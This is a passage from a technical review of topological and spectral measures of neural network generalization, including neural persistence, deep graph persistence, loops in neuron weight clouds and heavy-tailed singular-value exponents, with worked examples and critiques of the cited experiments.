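| First layer, EMNIST | 24 | 21 |
| First layer, Fashion-MNIST | 24 | 19 |
| First layer, MNIST | 24 | 20 |
| All later layers, all data sets | 144 | 0 |

A test that finds no difference does not prove there is none. These tests also treat the original and shuffled values as independent samples, although every shuffled matrix comes from one of the originals. Comparing each matrix with its own shuffled copy could reveal smaller shifts. But the changes were so small that any missed effect would hardly matter in practice.

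The arrangement of weights in a later layer can matter even though neural persistence is insensitive to it. In *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2025) trained 100 digit classifiers with five hidden layers of 512 neurons. Replacing any one layer's weights with fresh random values from the starting distribution reduced test accuracy from about 97 percent to roughly chance. Restoring a layer to its own starting weights instead barely changed accuracy, except in the first layer.

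This pattern may explain the shuffling result. If training leaves the later layers close to their random starting arrangement, they will have no rows or columns full of large weights for neural persistence to detect. The rest of the network still depends on those particular random values, so shuffling them would probably ruin its predictions while barely changing neural persistence. Mason-Williams and colleagues did not test neural persistence, but they found this kind of failure in other measures that use only the weights. One of these measures was alpha, an exponent that describes how a layer's squared singular values are distributed. Alpha was similar for restored and randomised layers, and its average rank correlation with test accuracy was −0.053.

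### How much the variance explains

Because the concentration of large weights plays no role in most layers, variance should account for most of the differences in neural persistence between networks. For each architecture and data set, Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a network's mean normalised neural persistence from the logarithm of the variance of all its weights. R² ranged from 93.27 to 99.85 percent and exceeded 96 percent in all but one of the 72 fits. For the linear classifiers, it was about 99 percent on each data set. In these classifiers, the concentration of large weights is much the same in every run on the same data, so variance is the main source of differences.

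These percentages are high partly because each fit compares 20 very similar networks. The networks share an architecture, a data set and all their training settings, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Their neural persistence does not vary much. Matrix size also affects neural persistence and differs between architectures, so one line could not describe all the networks together.

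The fits also do not show whether the small part of neural persistence that variance leaves unexplained carries information about generalization. The study did not test this, which would require a partial correlation between neural persistence and the generalization gap, controlling for variance, across networks that differ in more than their random seed. Still, anyone who claims that neural persistence predicts the gap now has to show that it does so better than variance, and the experiments so far give little reason to expect this.

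### Variance as a replacement

Early stopping depends only on how a measure changes within a run. Girrbach and colleagues found that neural persistence and variance changed together during training in the great majority of their networks. They then applied the same patience rule to variance, training for up to 40 epochs with burn-in periods from 0 to 25 epochs and patience from 1 to 10.

The table shows the average differences between the variance rule and the rule named in each column heading. Positive numbers mean that training ran longer or test accuracy was higher with the variance rule.

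| Data set | Epochs, compared with neural persistence | Accuracy (points), compared with neural persistence | Epochs, compared with validation | Accuracy (points), compared with validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | +2.33 | +0.014 | +1.43 | +0.204 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +1.31 | +0.019 | +1.99 | +0.050 |
| MNIST | +1.60 | +0.002 | +3.35 | +0.034 |

Early stopping based on the variance of the weights ended training one to two epochs later than early stopping based on neural persistence, with practically the same accuracy. Variance is simpler to calculate because it needs no sorting or spanning tree. But the extra training may cancel out the time this saves, because an epoch usually takes far longer than either calculation.

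As with the original results, the differences in accuracy are too small to show that either rule stops training at the right time, and a fixed number of epochs might have done as well. But the comparison removes a reason to prefer neural persistence, because its stopping results are no longer evidence that the topology contributes anything.

The experiment with dropout and batch normalization supports the same conclusion. On MNIST, variance separated the three groups of networks, as neural persistence had, so the spanning tree is not needed to tell them apart. The order of the groups was reversed because the two measures move in opposite directions. On Fashion-MNIST, neither measure separated the groups.

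After these results and the failed replication, the researchers wrote that it remains unclear whether a network's ability to generalize can be assessed from its weights alone. Their evidence comes from small fully connected networks, all trained with the Adam optimizer on small greyscale images. Convolutional networks and language models might develop more structure in their later layers. The finding also covers only graphs in which each edge is a single weight. Gogulapati points out that it does not show the same weakness in clouds of neuron weight vectors, where the filtration uses distances between whole vectors.

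### Why the norm failed where the variance worked

The variance result at first seems to conflict with the original control, in which the norm of all the weights never triggered Rieck and colleagues' stopping rule. The average squared weight equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the norm and the variance are closely related, and it seems odd that one would work for stopping and the other would not.

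The division by the largest weight is probably the explanation. Doubling every weight doubles the ordinary norm but changes neither neural persistence nor the variance of the rescaled weights. If only the largest weight doubles in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, the norm hardly changes, but every other rescaled weight is halved. This cuts their variance to about a quarter and lengthens almost every lifetime.

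Unlike the ordinary norm, neural persistence and the variance of the rescaled weights thus both respond to how far the largest weight exceeds the rest. Even the ratio of the average weight to the largest one, which needs no spanning tree, might capture much of the same information.

### The same function with a different value

Two networks that compute exactly the same function can have different neural persistence, a further weakness of the measure that can be shown without experiments. It follows from the rescaling of rectified linear units described earlier, which *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) sets out for any positive constant. A neuron's bias has to be rescaled along with its incoming weights, as the general formula in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) shows.

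The neuron in the first column of the original example has incoming weights of 1.0 and 0.5. If its inputs are 0.4 and 0.2, its bias is 0.1 and one of its outgoing weights is 0.7, the sum is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the neuron passes on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Rescaling by 10 multiplies the incoming weights and the bias by 10 and divides the outgoing weight by 10. The sum becomes 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the neuron still passes on 0.07 × 6 = 0.42. If the bias had stayed at 0.1, the neuron would have passed on 0.07 × 5.1 = 0.357.

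The layer's matrix now has the rows (10, 0.2, 0.6) and (5, 0.9, 0.3). If 10 is the largest weight in the network, dividing by it gives (1.0, 0.02, 0.06) and (0.5, 0.09, 0.03). The tree weights are 1.0, 0.5, 0.09 and 0.06, and the normalised neural persistence rises from 0.596 to about 0.860. Rescaling all three column neurons can give the layer any normalised neural persistence from 0.559 to just under 0.949 without changing any prediction, even if the network's largest weight stays in this layer.

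The variance of the rescaled weights fails the same test, rising in the example from about 0.085 to 0.130 when the first column grows tenfold. Variance and neural persistence increase together here, contrary to their usual relation in trained networks, because the rescaling also concentrates the large weights in one column. Replacing neural persistence with variance saves computation, but variance does not measure the function either.

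The same objection applies to measures of how flat the training loss is around a trained network. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used such rescalings to move a network to an arbitrarily sharper minimum without changing the function it computes. Since generalization depends only on that function, a quantity that changes under rescaling cannot determine generalization for every setting of the weights.

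However, ordinary training reaches only some of these rescaled networks. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) studied gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. They proved that for every hidden neuron, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant throughout training.

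A short calculation shows why. Write u for the vector of incoming weights (including any bias), v for the vector of outgoing weights, and g_u and g_v for the gradients of the training loss with respect to them. Replacing u by cu and v by v/c leaves the loss unchanged for every positive c, so the derivative with respect to c at c = 1 is zero:

u · g_u − v · g_v = 0

Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient, so the squared length of u changes at the rate −2u · g_u and that of v at the rate −2v · g_v. These rates are equal, so the difference between the squared lengths stays constant.

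This rules out most rescaled copies. In the example, the squared incoming weights of the first column neuron add up to 1.25 before the tenfold rescaling and 125 after it. If the squared outgoing weights also added up to 1.25 before rescaling, the difference between the two sums would rise from 0 to almost 125, so gradient flow starting from balanced weights could never reach the rescaled network. For a neuron with nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, only one scaling gives any particular difference, so the starting weights determine which scaling training can reach.

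Real training follows this rule only approximately because its steps are finite. Adam, which both groups used for their deep networks, also breaks the equality in the calculation because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Two training methods may therefore scale neurons differently and produce different neural persistence for similar functions.

The scale of the neurons can also affect what a network later learns. Neyshabur and colleagues trained pairs of networks that initially computed the same function, one with balanced weights and one with randomly chosen neurons rescaled. Ordinary gradient-based training did considerably worse from the unbalanced start. A statistic that depends on scale could therefore carry some information about how training went, even though rescaling the neurons of a trained network doesn't change the function it computes.

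The Euclidean norm of the weights also changes under rescaling, but *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* reports that the norm, paired with a sharpness measure, can help explain differences in generalization in suitable training regimes, such as stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The paper therefore treats invariance to rescaling as desirable but not essential. Neural persistence could be useful in the same limited way, but showing this would require evidence that it ranks networks by their generalization gap under a fixed training recipe, and does so better than the variance of the weights.

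## Deep graph persistence and other summaries of the whole network

Girrbach and colleagues criticised neural persistence and then proposed a replacement that treats the network as a single graph. They wanted to remove the dependence on variance and to account for how one layer connects to the next, which averaging over layers ignores.

Swapping the outgoing weights of two neurons in a network with one hidden layer, while leaving their incoming weights alone, shows this fault. Each neuron still detects the same pattern but now passes it to the outputs with the other neuron's weights, so the network generally computes a different function. The second layer's matrix has the same rows in a different order, so its spanning tree has the same weights and the average neural persistence does not change.

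### The strongest path from each input to each output

Deep graph persistence first standardises each layer's weights by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then takes absolute values and divides them by the largest one in the network, so that every edge has a strength between 0 and 1.

A path from an input a to an output b is as strong as its weakest edge. The score of the pair is the strength of its strongest path:

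S(a, b) = max over paths (min over the edges of the path)

These scores form a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each output. Deep graph persistence is the neural persistence of this matrix, including the extra 1 for the surviving component.

A network with two hidden layers of 650 neurons each has 422,500 paths between each input and each output, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them. It works backwards from the outputs and stores only each neuron's best score for each output. For a digit classifier, the final matrix is 784 by 10 (inputs by outputs), regardless of the number of hidden layers.

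The example below has two inputs (X1 and X2), two hidden neurons (H1 and H2) and two outputs (Y1 and Y2). Both layers have a mean weight of 0. Their standard deviations are 0.7 and 0.09.

| Edge | Weight | Standardised | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1–H1 | 1.1 | 1.571 | 1.00 |
| X1–H2 | 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.09 |
| X2–H1 | −0.5 | −0.714 | 0.45 |
| X2–H2 | −0.7 | −1.000 | 0.64 |
| H1–Y1 | 0.13 | 1.444 | 0.92 |
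| H1–Y2 | −0.11 | −1.222 | 0.78 |
| H2–Y1 | −0.05 | −0.556 | 0.35 |
| H2–Y2 | 0.03 | 0.333 | 0.21 |

From X1 to Y1, the path through H1 has strength 0.92 and the path through H2 has strength 0.09, so the score is 0.92. The full matrix has the rows (0.92, 0.78) and (0.45, 0.45). Its spanning tree has weights 0.92, 0.78 and 0.45, which give a deep graph persistence of about 1.163 with p = 2. Dividing by √3, as for neural persistence, gives 0.672.

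Standardisation matters here because the second layer's raw weights are small. Without it, their strengths would be at most 0.12, every score would equal a second-layer strength, and the first layer would not affect the result.

Swapping the outgoing weights of H1 and H2 changes the scores to (0.35, 0.21) and (0.64, 0.64) and raises the normalised value to 0.749. If the hidden neurons are rectified linear units without biases, the swap also moves the input (1, 0) from class Y1 to Y2. Deep graph persistence therefore detects a change in wiring that layer averages do not.

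### Variance and early stopping

Girrbach and colleagues found no visible trend between deep graph persistence and the variance of the weights in the trained networks. The two measures also did not consistently move together during training, whereas neural persistence and variance mostly did. Deep graph persistence may still depend partly on the set of weight values, because dividing by the largest standardised weight makes it sensitive to how extreme that weight is.

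This independence did not improve early stopping. With the new measure, training stopped 1.04 epochs earlier on EMNIST and 2.25 epochs earlier on MNIST than with neural persistence, but 0.03 epochs later on Fashion-MNIST. Test accuracy differed by at most 0.006 percentage points. The researchers therefore turned to a task in which the measure can be computed using data.

### Detecting corrupted images

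That task is detecting covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a network receives and those it was trained on. For a given image, Girrbach and colleagues multiply each weight by the activation of the neuron it leaves, then calculate the path scores and the spanning tree as before. They keep the whole sorted list of tree weights and measure its distance from the average list for each class, using 1,000 labelled training images. Each image becomes a vector with one distance per class.

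To test a batch, they compare its vectors with those of clean images, one class distance at a time, using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with a correction for multiple testing. If any test finds a difference, the method flags the batch. They compared three other representations within the same procedure:

- the softmax outputs, which are the network's class probabilities
- Topological Uncertainty, which applies the layer-by-layer method of neural persistence to the weights multiplied by activations
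- MAGDiff, which uses all the multiplied weights of the final layer

The table shows the percentage of corrupted 100-image batches that each method detected, averaged over different corruption strengths and proportions of corrupted images.

| Data set and corruption | Softmax | Topological Uncertainty | MAGDiff | Deep graph persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 18.9 | 31.3 | 38.5 | 50.9 |
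| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 5.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels blacked out | 36.6 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 11.8 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 10.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian noise | 43.1 | 16.1 | 32.8 | 40.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels blacked out | 35.4 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 54.4 |
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | 65.0 | 37.2 | 51.3 | 79.2 |
| MNIST, pixels blacked out | 66.8 | 62.3 | 66.0 | 58.1 |

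The gains are large for noise on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The method flagged at most about 2 percent of clean batches, so false alarms do not explain these gains. But it did worse than the alternatives on rotated and zoomed images, which the main comparison excludes. The networks were small and fully connected, with only modest accuracy on CIFAR-10.

An ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time, separates standardisation from the path construction. Girrbach and colleagues ran it on MNIST only, because Topological Uncertainty is expensive to calculate. These are the detection rates for batches of 100 images:

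| Method | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Pixels blacked out | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological Uncertainty | 37.2 | 21.3 | 62.3 | 12.4 |
| Topological Uncertainty with standardisation | 75.1 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 18.5 |
| Paths without standardisation | 67.7 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 11.3 |
| Paths with standardisation | 79.2 | 64.7 | 58.1 | 20.2 |

For Gaussian noise, standardising each layer gives about 90 percent of the total improvement without any paths through the network, and adding the paths raises the detection rate by only 4 more points. Paths without standardisation also help considerably, so the two changes probably correct some of the same imbalance between layers. Standardising MAGDiff's inputs in the same way would test whether the spanning tree is needed.

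### From independence of variance to function

A measure that does not depend on the variance does not necessarily reflect what the network computes. A random number, for example, is independent of the variance. The small network above shows the problem in both directions.

Rescaling H1 by a factor of 10, as in the earlier example, leaves the function unchanged but raises the normalised deep graph persistence from 0.672 to about 0.904. This is three times the change caused by swapping the outgoing weights, which did alter the function. Standardisation cancels the rescaling of a whole layer but not of a single neuron.

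Like neural persistence, deep graph persistence can stay the same when weights change sign. Reversing the sign of every weight in the last layer turns the highest output into the lowest but leaves deep graph persistence at 0.672.

Inputs that carry no information cause another problem. If a pixel is zero in every image, its weights don't affect any prediction, so the training loss doesn't change them. The pixel still has a row in the score matrix, so the tree must include an edge to it. Multiplying by activations removes these arbitrary weights, which may be part of why the detection method works.

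Girrbach and colleagues did not test whether deep graph persistence can be used to rank trained networks by their generalization gap. The detection results do not show whether it can, because they compare different images in the same network, whereas predicting generalization requires comparing different networks. They also use the whole list of tree weights, not the single number that defines deep graph persistence.

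### Distances between successive diagrams

*Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set* (Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2021) proposes tracking how much a topological summary changes during training, rather than its value. The method represents all the fully connected layers as one directed graph. A negative weight becomes an edge in the opposite direction, which preserves its sign, and biases become edges from extra vertices. After every training batch, the method computes the persistence diagram for components, loops and higher-dimensional voids, and measures its distance from the previous diagram.

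They trained networks on images and news articles while varying the layer size, learning rate, dropout and number of classes, with five random seeds per configuration. For each run, they correlated the running total of the distances with validation accuracy at 20 points. The average correlation was 0.89 on MNIST and 0.82 to 0.84 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It was 0.62 on the news articles, and 0.42 and 0.61 when the network sat on top of frozen convolutional layers. The paper's text gives all the averages as above 0.8, but these last three are lower.

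Even the high correlations are weak evidence, because a running total of distances can never fall, and validation accuracy also tends to rise before leveling off. If accuracy closes 22 percent of the remaining gap to its ceiling between consecutive checkpoints, then over 20 checkpoints its correlation with the checkpoint number alone is 0.86, higher than five of the six reported averages.

As a control, the researchers changed the order of the training examples and found that the distance curves stayed nearly the same. But the total distance the weights travel might behave the same way, and it is far easier to calculate. The study should have included that baseline, since the topological calculation took about a week on a large server. A running total also cannot fall when validation accuracy does, so it cannot signal overfitting that way. At best it levels off when the weights stop changing,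 and in the learning-rate experiments it levelled off before accuracy had stabilised.

### Overfitting and convolutional filters

Watanabe and Yamana try to detect overfitting directly. According to Girrbach and colleagues, they apply persistent homology to subgraphs that span two layers, which places their method between neural persistence and a summary of the whole network. Their 2021 paper addresses detection without any data, and their 2022 paper extends the idea to convolutional networks. Two-layer subgraphs can capture some of the connection structure that a layer average leaves out, but overfitted networks often have larger weights too, so a convincing test has to compare the detector with the variance and norm of the same weights.

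*Convolutional Persistence as a Remedy to Neural Model Analysis* (Khramtsova and colleagues, 2023) studies the space that a convolutional layer's filters occupy and defines a persistence-based metric intended to indicate how well the network generalizes to the test set. This approach avoids the large, mostly empty matrices that made neural persistence redundant for convolutional layers. It builds on *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks* (Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson, 2018), which argued that a topological model can organize the information in convolutional weights.

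Khramtsova and colleagues also examine how training methods affect the topology of the filters. The training method is therefore a likely confounder, so a test of the metric should keep the training method fixed and control for the filters' norms.

### Pruning and the spanning tree

Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller. Iterative magnitude pruning, a standard method, repeatedly trains the network and removes the weights closest to zero. Balwani and Krzyston (2022), in *Zeroth-Order Topological Insights into Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, suggest that the method works because the surviving weights largely coincide with each layer's maximum spanning tree, and so preserve H0.

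A layer with m inputs and n outputs has mn weights, and its tree has m + n − 1 edges. The most that pruning can shrink the layer without losing any of H0 is therefore by a factor of

mn / (m + n − 1)

For two layers of 650 neurons, the factor is about 325. It depends only on the size of the layer, so it is the same for a trained network, an untrained one and one with shuffled weights. It therefore cannot measure how many weights a particular network needs for its predictions.

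Balwani and Krzyston also proved a lower bound on how many of the tree's edges are among the layer's m + n − 1 largest weights. This bound, too, depends only on m and n, and is about 17 percent for the 650-by-650 layer and 0.7 percent for a layer with 784 inputs and 10 outputs. They acknowledge that the bound is loose, and the overlap in their simulations was higher. Some overlap is inevitable because every neuron's strongest connection belongs to the tree, so the result needs a comparison with untrained or shuffled layers, which is missing. They also propose a version of pruning that always keeps the tree, but they do not report whether it preserves accuracy better than ordinary magnitude pruning.

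More recent work has not settled on the topological explanation. Redman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, describe the mechanism as still unclear and investigate whether pruning uncovers neurons that respond to small patches of the image. *Iterative Magnitude Pruning Reduces Weight-Space Coupling* reports that pruning reduces the coupling between parameters. Its comparison of pruned networks with smaller unpruned ones suggests that the lower parameter count alone does not explain the effect. A topological explanation needs a similar comparison.

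### Stopping rules based on activations

Wu and colleagues' activation-based stopping rule also compares successive topological summaries. Its reported advantage over validation loss depends heavily on how much data is held out from training for validation.

In the experiments with scarce data, networks stopped by the topological rule were trained on 10 percent of the original training set. For the validation rule, that 10 percent was split between training and validation. With an even split, the topological rule gave accuracy 1.57 percentage points higher on MNIST and 0.70 points higher on Fashion-MNIST. When nine tenths went to training, its accuracy was 0.73 points lower on MNIST and 1.15 points lower on Fashion-MNIST. The topological rule stopped training about three to four epochs earlier in all four comparisons. The original advantage seems to come mostly from the extra training data.

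On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where validation used 10 percent of the full training set, the topological rule gained about 1 point when it monitored the fully connected layers. Functional persistence, an earlier activation-based rule by Zhang and Lin (2024), was more accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but trained for about 9 and 17 more epochs, respectively.

The summary in Wu and colleagues' main rule also contains little information about how the neurons are connected. They sort the correlations on all edges outside the maximum spanning tree and add up the differences between this list and the previous epoch's. A graph of 400 neurons, the size in their timing experiment, has 79,800 edges, and only 399 belong to the tree. The rule therefore compares almost the whole distribution of correlations, and shuffling the correlations among pairs of neurons would hardly change the result. A variant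 that uses ordinary persistence diagrams for loops depends more on how the correlations are arranged among the neurons. With the smaller validation set, it was 0.40 points more accurate than validation-based stopping on MNIST, after 22 more epochs of training, and 1.00 point less accurate on Fashion-MNIST.

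## Neuron weight vectors compared with norms and singular values

A cloud of neuron weight vectors preserves more information about the weight matrix than neural persistence does, because its distances depend on whole vectors, including their signs, rather than on the sizes of single connections. The cloud can also be searched for loops, which are rings of neurons whose weights change gradually. It omits biases and outgoing weights, and rescaling a rectified linear unit changes it.

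### A ring of edge detectors

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained 100 networks on MNIST and collected the 6,400 convolutional filters from their first layers. Each filter is a 3-by-3 grid of weights, so they treated it as a point with nine coordinates. They centred and normalised the filters, then kept the 30 percent of points in the densest regions. These points formed a circle of edge detectors, with the direction of the edge turning steadily around the circle.

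They took a long-lived loop as a sign of a simple structure that should generalize. The longest loop lasted 1.27 in networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 1.10 in networks trained on MNIST. A network trained on SVHN scored 54 percent on MNIST, while one trained on MNIST scored 11 percent on SVHN. These results fit the hypothesis, but they cover just two data sets, and SVHN is more varied. The loop's lifetime also tracked test accuracy during training, but so do many other quantities.

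A further experiment fixed the first-layer filters and trained the other layers on MNIST. Networks with an ideal circle of edge detectors scored 28 percent on SVHN, compared with 12 percent for networks with random filters. The circle helped, but edge detectors may be useful whether or not they form a loop. A closer control would use the same number of edge detectors in only four directions, each repeated many times. The study also did not compare loop lifetimes with the norms or singular values of the filters.

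### What the inner products determine

Write W for a layer's weight matrix, with one row w_i for each neuron, and G = WWᵀ for the matrix of inner products between rows. The squared distance between two neurons is

|w_i − w_j|² = G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij

The Vietoris–Rips complex depends only on the distances between the rows of W, so the Gram matrix G = WWᵀ determines the whole persistence diagram. The diagonal of G contains the squared row norms, and its nonzero eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W. Norms, singular values, effective rank and loops can therefore all be computed from G.

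The singular value decomposition shows what each summary leaves out. It writes W as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, V contains the input patterns to which the layer responds, and U describes how strongly each neuron takes part in each pattern. Therefore G = WWᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ. The diagram depends on both Σ and U, so it can contain more information than the singular values, but neither summary depends on V. For example, shuffling the pixel weights of a first layer in the same way for every neuron leaves the diagram unchanged, although the network now responds to an ordinary picture as it used to respond to a scrambled one.

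Two small layers, each with two inputs and eight neurons, show that the diagram contains information beyond the norms and singular values. In the first layer, the weight vectors are eight equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. In the second, they are the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each taken twice. In both layers, the two columns of the weight matrix are perpendicular and the squared entries in each column add up to 4, so both singular values are 2.

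| | Eight points on a circle | Four points, each taken twice |
|---|---|---|
| Row norms | all 1 | all 1 |
| Singular values | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Loop appears | 0.765 | 1.414 |
| Loop disappears | 1.848 | 2 |
| Lifetime of the loop | 1.082 | 0.586 |
| Total H0 persistence | 5.36 | 4.24 |
| Mean distance between points | 1.44 | 1.38 |

On the circle, neighbouring points join at a threshold of 0.765. The loop they form persists until the threshold reaches 1.848, the longest side of the smallest triangle that contains the centre. In the second layer, the duplicate points merge at 0 and leave a square, whose loop fills when the diagonals appear at 2.

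The two layers can also compute different functions. The output of a rectified linear unit without a bias bends along the line perpendicular to its weight vector, so neurons with opposite weight vectors share a line. The first layer's output can therefore bend along four lines, while the second's can bend along only two. The two layers cannot be distinguished by any statistic based only on row norms and singular values.

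However, the mean distance between points also differs, and it can be computed without topology. Whether loops add anything in trained networks is an empirical question, and a test of it should control for simple statistics of the distances as well as for the spectrum (the list of singular values).

### Networks trained with true and random labels

Gogulapati tested this on Fashion-MNIST with networks of five hidden layers. For each of five random seeds, Gogulapati trained three copies of the same starting network, one on the true labels, one on labels shuffled once at the start, and one on labels reshuffled at every epoch. All three copies received the images in the same order. The main outcome was the total H1 persistence of 128 neurons in the third hidden layer, averaged over 100 epochs, with every weight vector scaled to length 1.

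The table gives this outcome and two measurements from the end of training. The ranges are standard deviations across seeds.

| Labels | Loop persistence, average over training | Loop persistence, end of training | Effective rank, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4.36 ± 0.20 | 4.38 ± 0.36 | 110.8 ± 0.4 |
| Shuffled once | 2.74 ± 0.23 | 2.76 ± 0.40 | 119.1 ± 0.5 |
| Reshuffled every epoch | 2.58 ± 0.41 | 2.35 ± 0.46 | 119.0 ± 0.5 |

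Loop persistence was higher with true labels than with either kind of random labels in all five seeds, but five seeds are too few to reach significance under the planned test. The test calculates how often differences this large would arise if each seed's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Five seeds give 32 possible sign patterns, and the two in which all signs agree are the most extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Correcting for the seven planned comparisons raises it to 0.4375. With nine seeds, the p-value for differences that all had the same sign would have stayed below 0.05 even after the correction.

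The difference is large compared with the variation between seeds, so it is probably real for this layer and training recipe. It does not hold in the fourth hidden layer, where the averages over training were 5.22 with true labels and 5.13 with labels shuffled once. By the end of training, the value in that layer was lower with true labels (4.62) than with shuffled labels (6.03).

Even in the third layer, the loops may only reflect a change in the spectrum. The effective rank of the same normalised clouds separates true from random labels more clearly than loop persistence. At the end of training, the gap between true labels and labels shuffled once was about 16 times the larger of the two standard deviations for effective rank, but about 4 times for loop persistence. The networks also differed in how well they fitted their targets, fitting 99.5 percent of true labels and 67.9 percent of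 labels shuffled once.

Gogulapati then tested whether topology helps to identify the kind of labels early in training. A classifier used measurements averaged over the first five epochs to predict which of the three conditions a network belonged to. It was trained on the networks from four seeds and tested on the three networks from the fifth, with each seed held out in turn.

| Measurements | Number of features | Correct out of 15 | Balanced accuracy (%) |
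|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | 1,090 | 9 | 60.0 |
| Conventional diagnostics | 94 | 10 | 66.7 |
| Both | 1,184 | 9 | 60.0 |

The conventional diagnostics were row norms, distances between neurons, the three largest singular values, effective rank, and training statistics such as the loss. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each of the three conditions, and guessing would give 33.3 percent.

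These results do not show that topology adds anything, but they cannot rule it out. One network accounts for the whole difference between the scores. Even if the 15 results were independent, 9 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 36 to 80 percent. Each classifier also had only 12 training examples, so with 1,090 features it could fit almost any labels. Topology made up 92 percent of the combined features, and the combined classifier scored the same as the topological one on every held-out seed. A classifier could easily have missed useful topological features among the others.

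The task left little room to improve on the conventional diagnostics. By the fifth epoch, the training loss was 0.28 with true labels and 2.30 with both kinds of random labels, so the loss alone identifies the true-label networks. The two random conditions were statistically identical during the first epoch and had nearly the same loss and accuracy after the fifth. The conventional diagnostics scored 66.7 percent, the average expected from a classifier that always recognises true labels and guesses between the two random conditions.

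A more informative experiment would train many networks on true labels, vary their generalization gap, and test whether loops predict the gap after controlling for norms, distances and singular values. It could also compare each trained layer with random point clouds that have the same row norms and singular values. Gogulapati notes that the study did not include this comparison.

### Predicting accuracy from the singular values alone

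Singular values have been tested as predictors of performance in much larger studies than loops have. The best-known approach is Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization. It describes the largest squared singular values λ of a layer by a power law, with density proportional to λ^(−α). Doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter if α is 2 and to a sixteenth if α is 4. A small α therefore means a heavy tail, with some singular values far larger than the rest.

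A common estimate of α, the Hill estimator, uses the k largest values and the next largest one, λ₀:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i / λ₀)

If the three largest values are 8, 4 and 2 and the next is 1, the logarithms add up to 4.16 and α is about 1.72. Multiplying the matrix by a constant does not change the ratios, so α depends on the shape of the spectrum and not its scale.

On this theory, training builds up correlations among the weights, which produce the heavy tail. Layers with α between about 2 and 6 count as well trained, and those with α above 6 as undertrained. *SETOL* (2025) and *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) treat an α near 2 as ideal. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) associates values below 2 with overfitting.

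α is practical because it can be computed without data. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) reported that a weighted average of the exponents correlated well with the published accuracies of pretrained image classifiers. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) extended the analysis to hundreds of models. To compute the weighted α, each layer's exponent is multiplied by the logarithm of that layer's largest squared singular value, and the results are averaged over the layers. The table shows the size of Kendall's τ between each measure and reported test performance for four series of image classifiers.

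| Series | Models | Euclidean norm | Largest singular value | Weighted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weighted α did no better than the largest singular value in the three small series and did better only in the series of 19 models. The models in a series differ mainly in depth, and deeper ones tend to be more accurate, so counting layers might have ranked them nearly as well.

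Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed about 150 image classifiers that varied in depth and training settings. Among networks of the same depth, those with a lower average α tended to have higher test accuracy. In one of the contest's two tasks, depth confounded this relation, which reversed when they pooled networks of different depths (Simpson's paradox). Average α may therefore help compare training settings for a fixed architecture, but it can mislead when the architectures differ.

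These studies also predict test performance rather than the generalization gap. The two can rank language models differently, because such models often do not fully fit their training data. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 measures on 360 translation networks and 51 pretrained language models. Measures of the spectrum's shape predicted test performance better than norms did. Several measures that use training data predicted the gap well but failed to predict test error.

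### Criticisms of the exponent

The tail may not follow a power law. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) found that most singular values of trained networks behaved like those of random matrices, while the largest ones and their associated vectors appeared to carry learned information. In most of the networks they examined, the largest values had no well-defined tail exponent. A fitted α can still summarise such a tail, but its value depends on where the fit begins.

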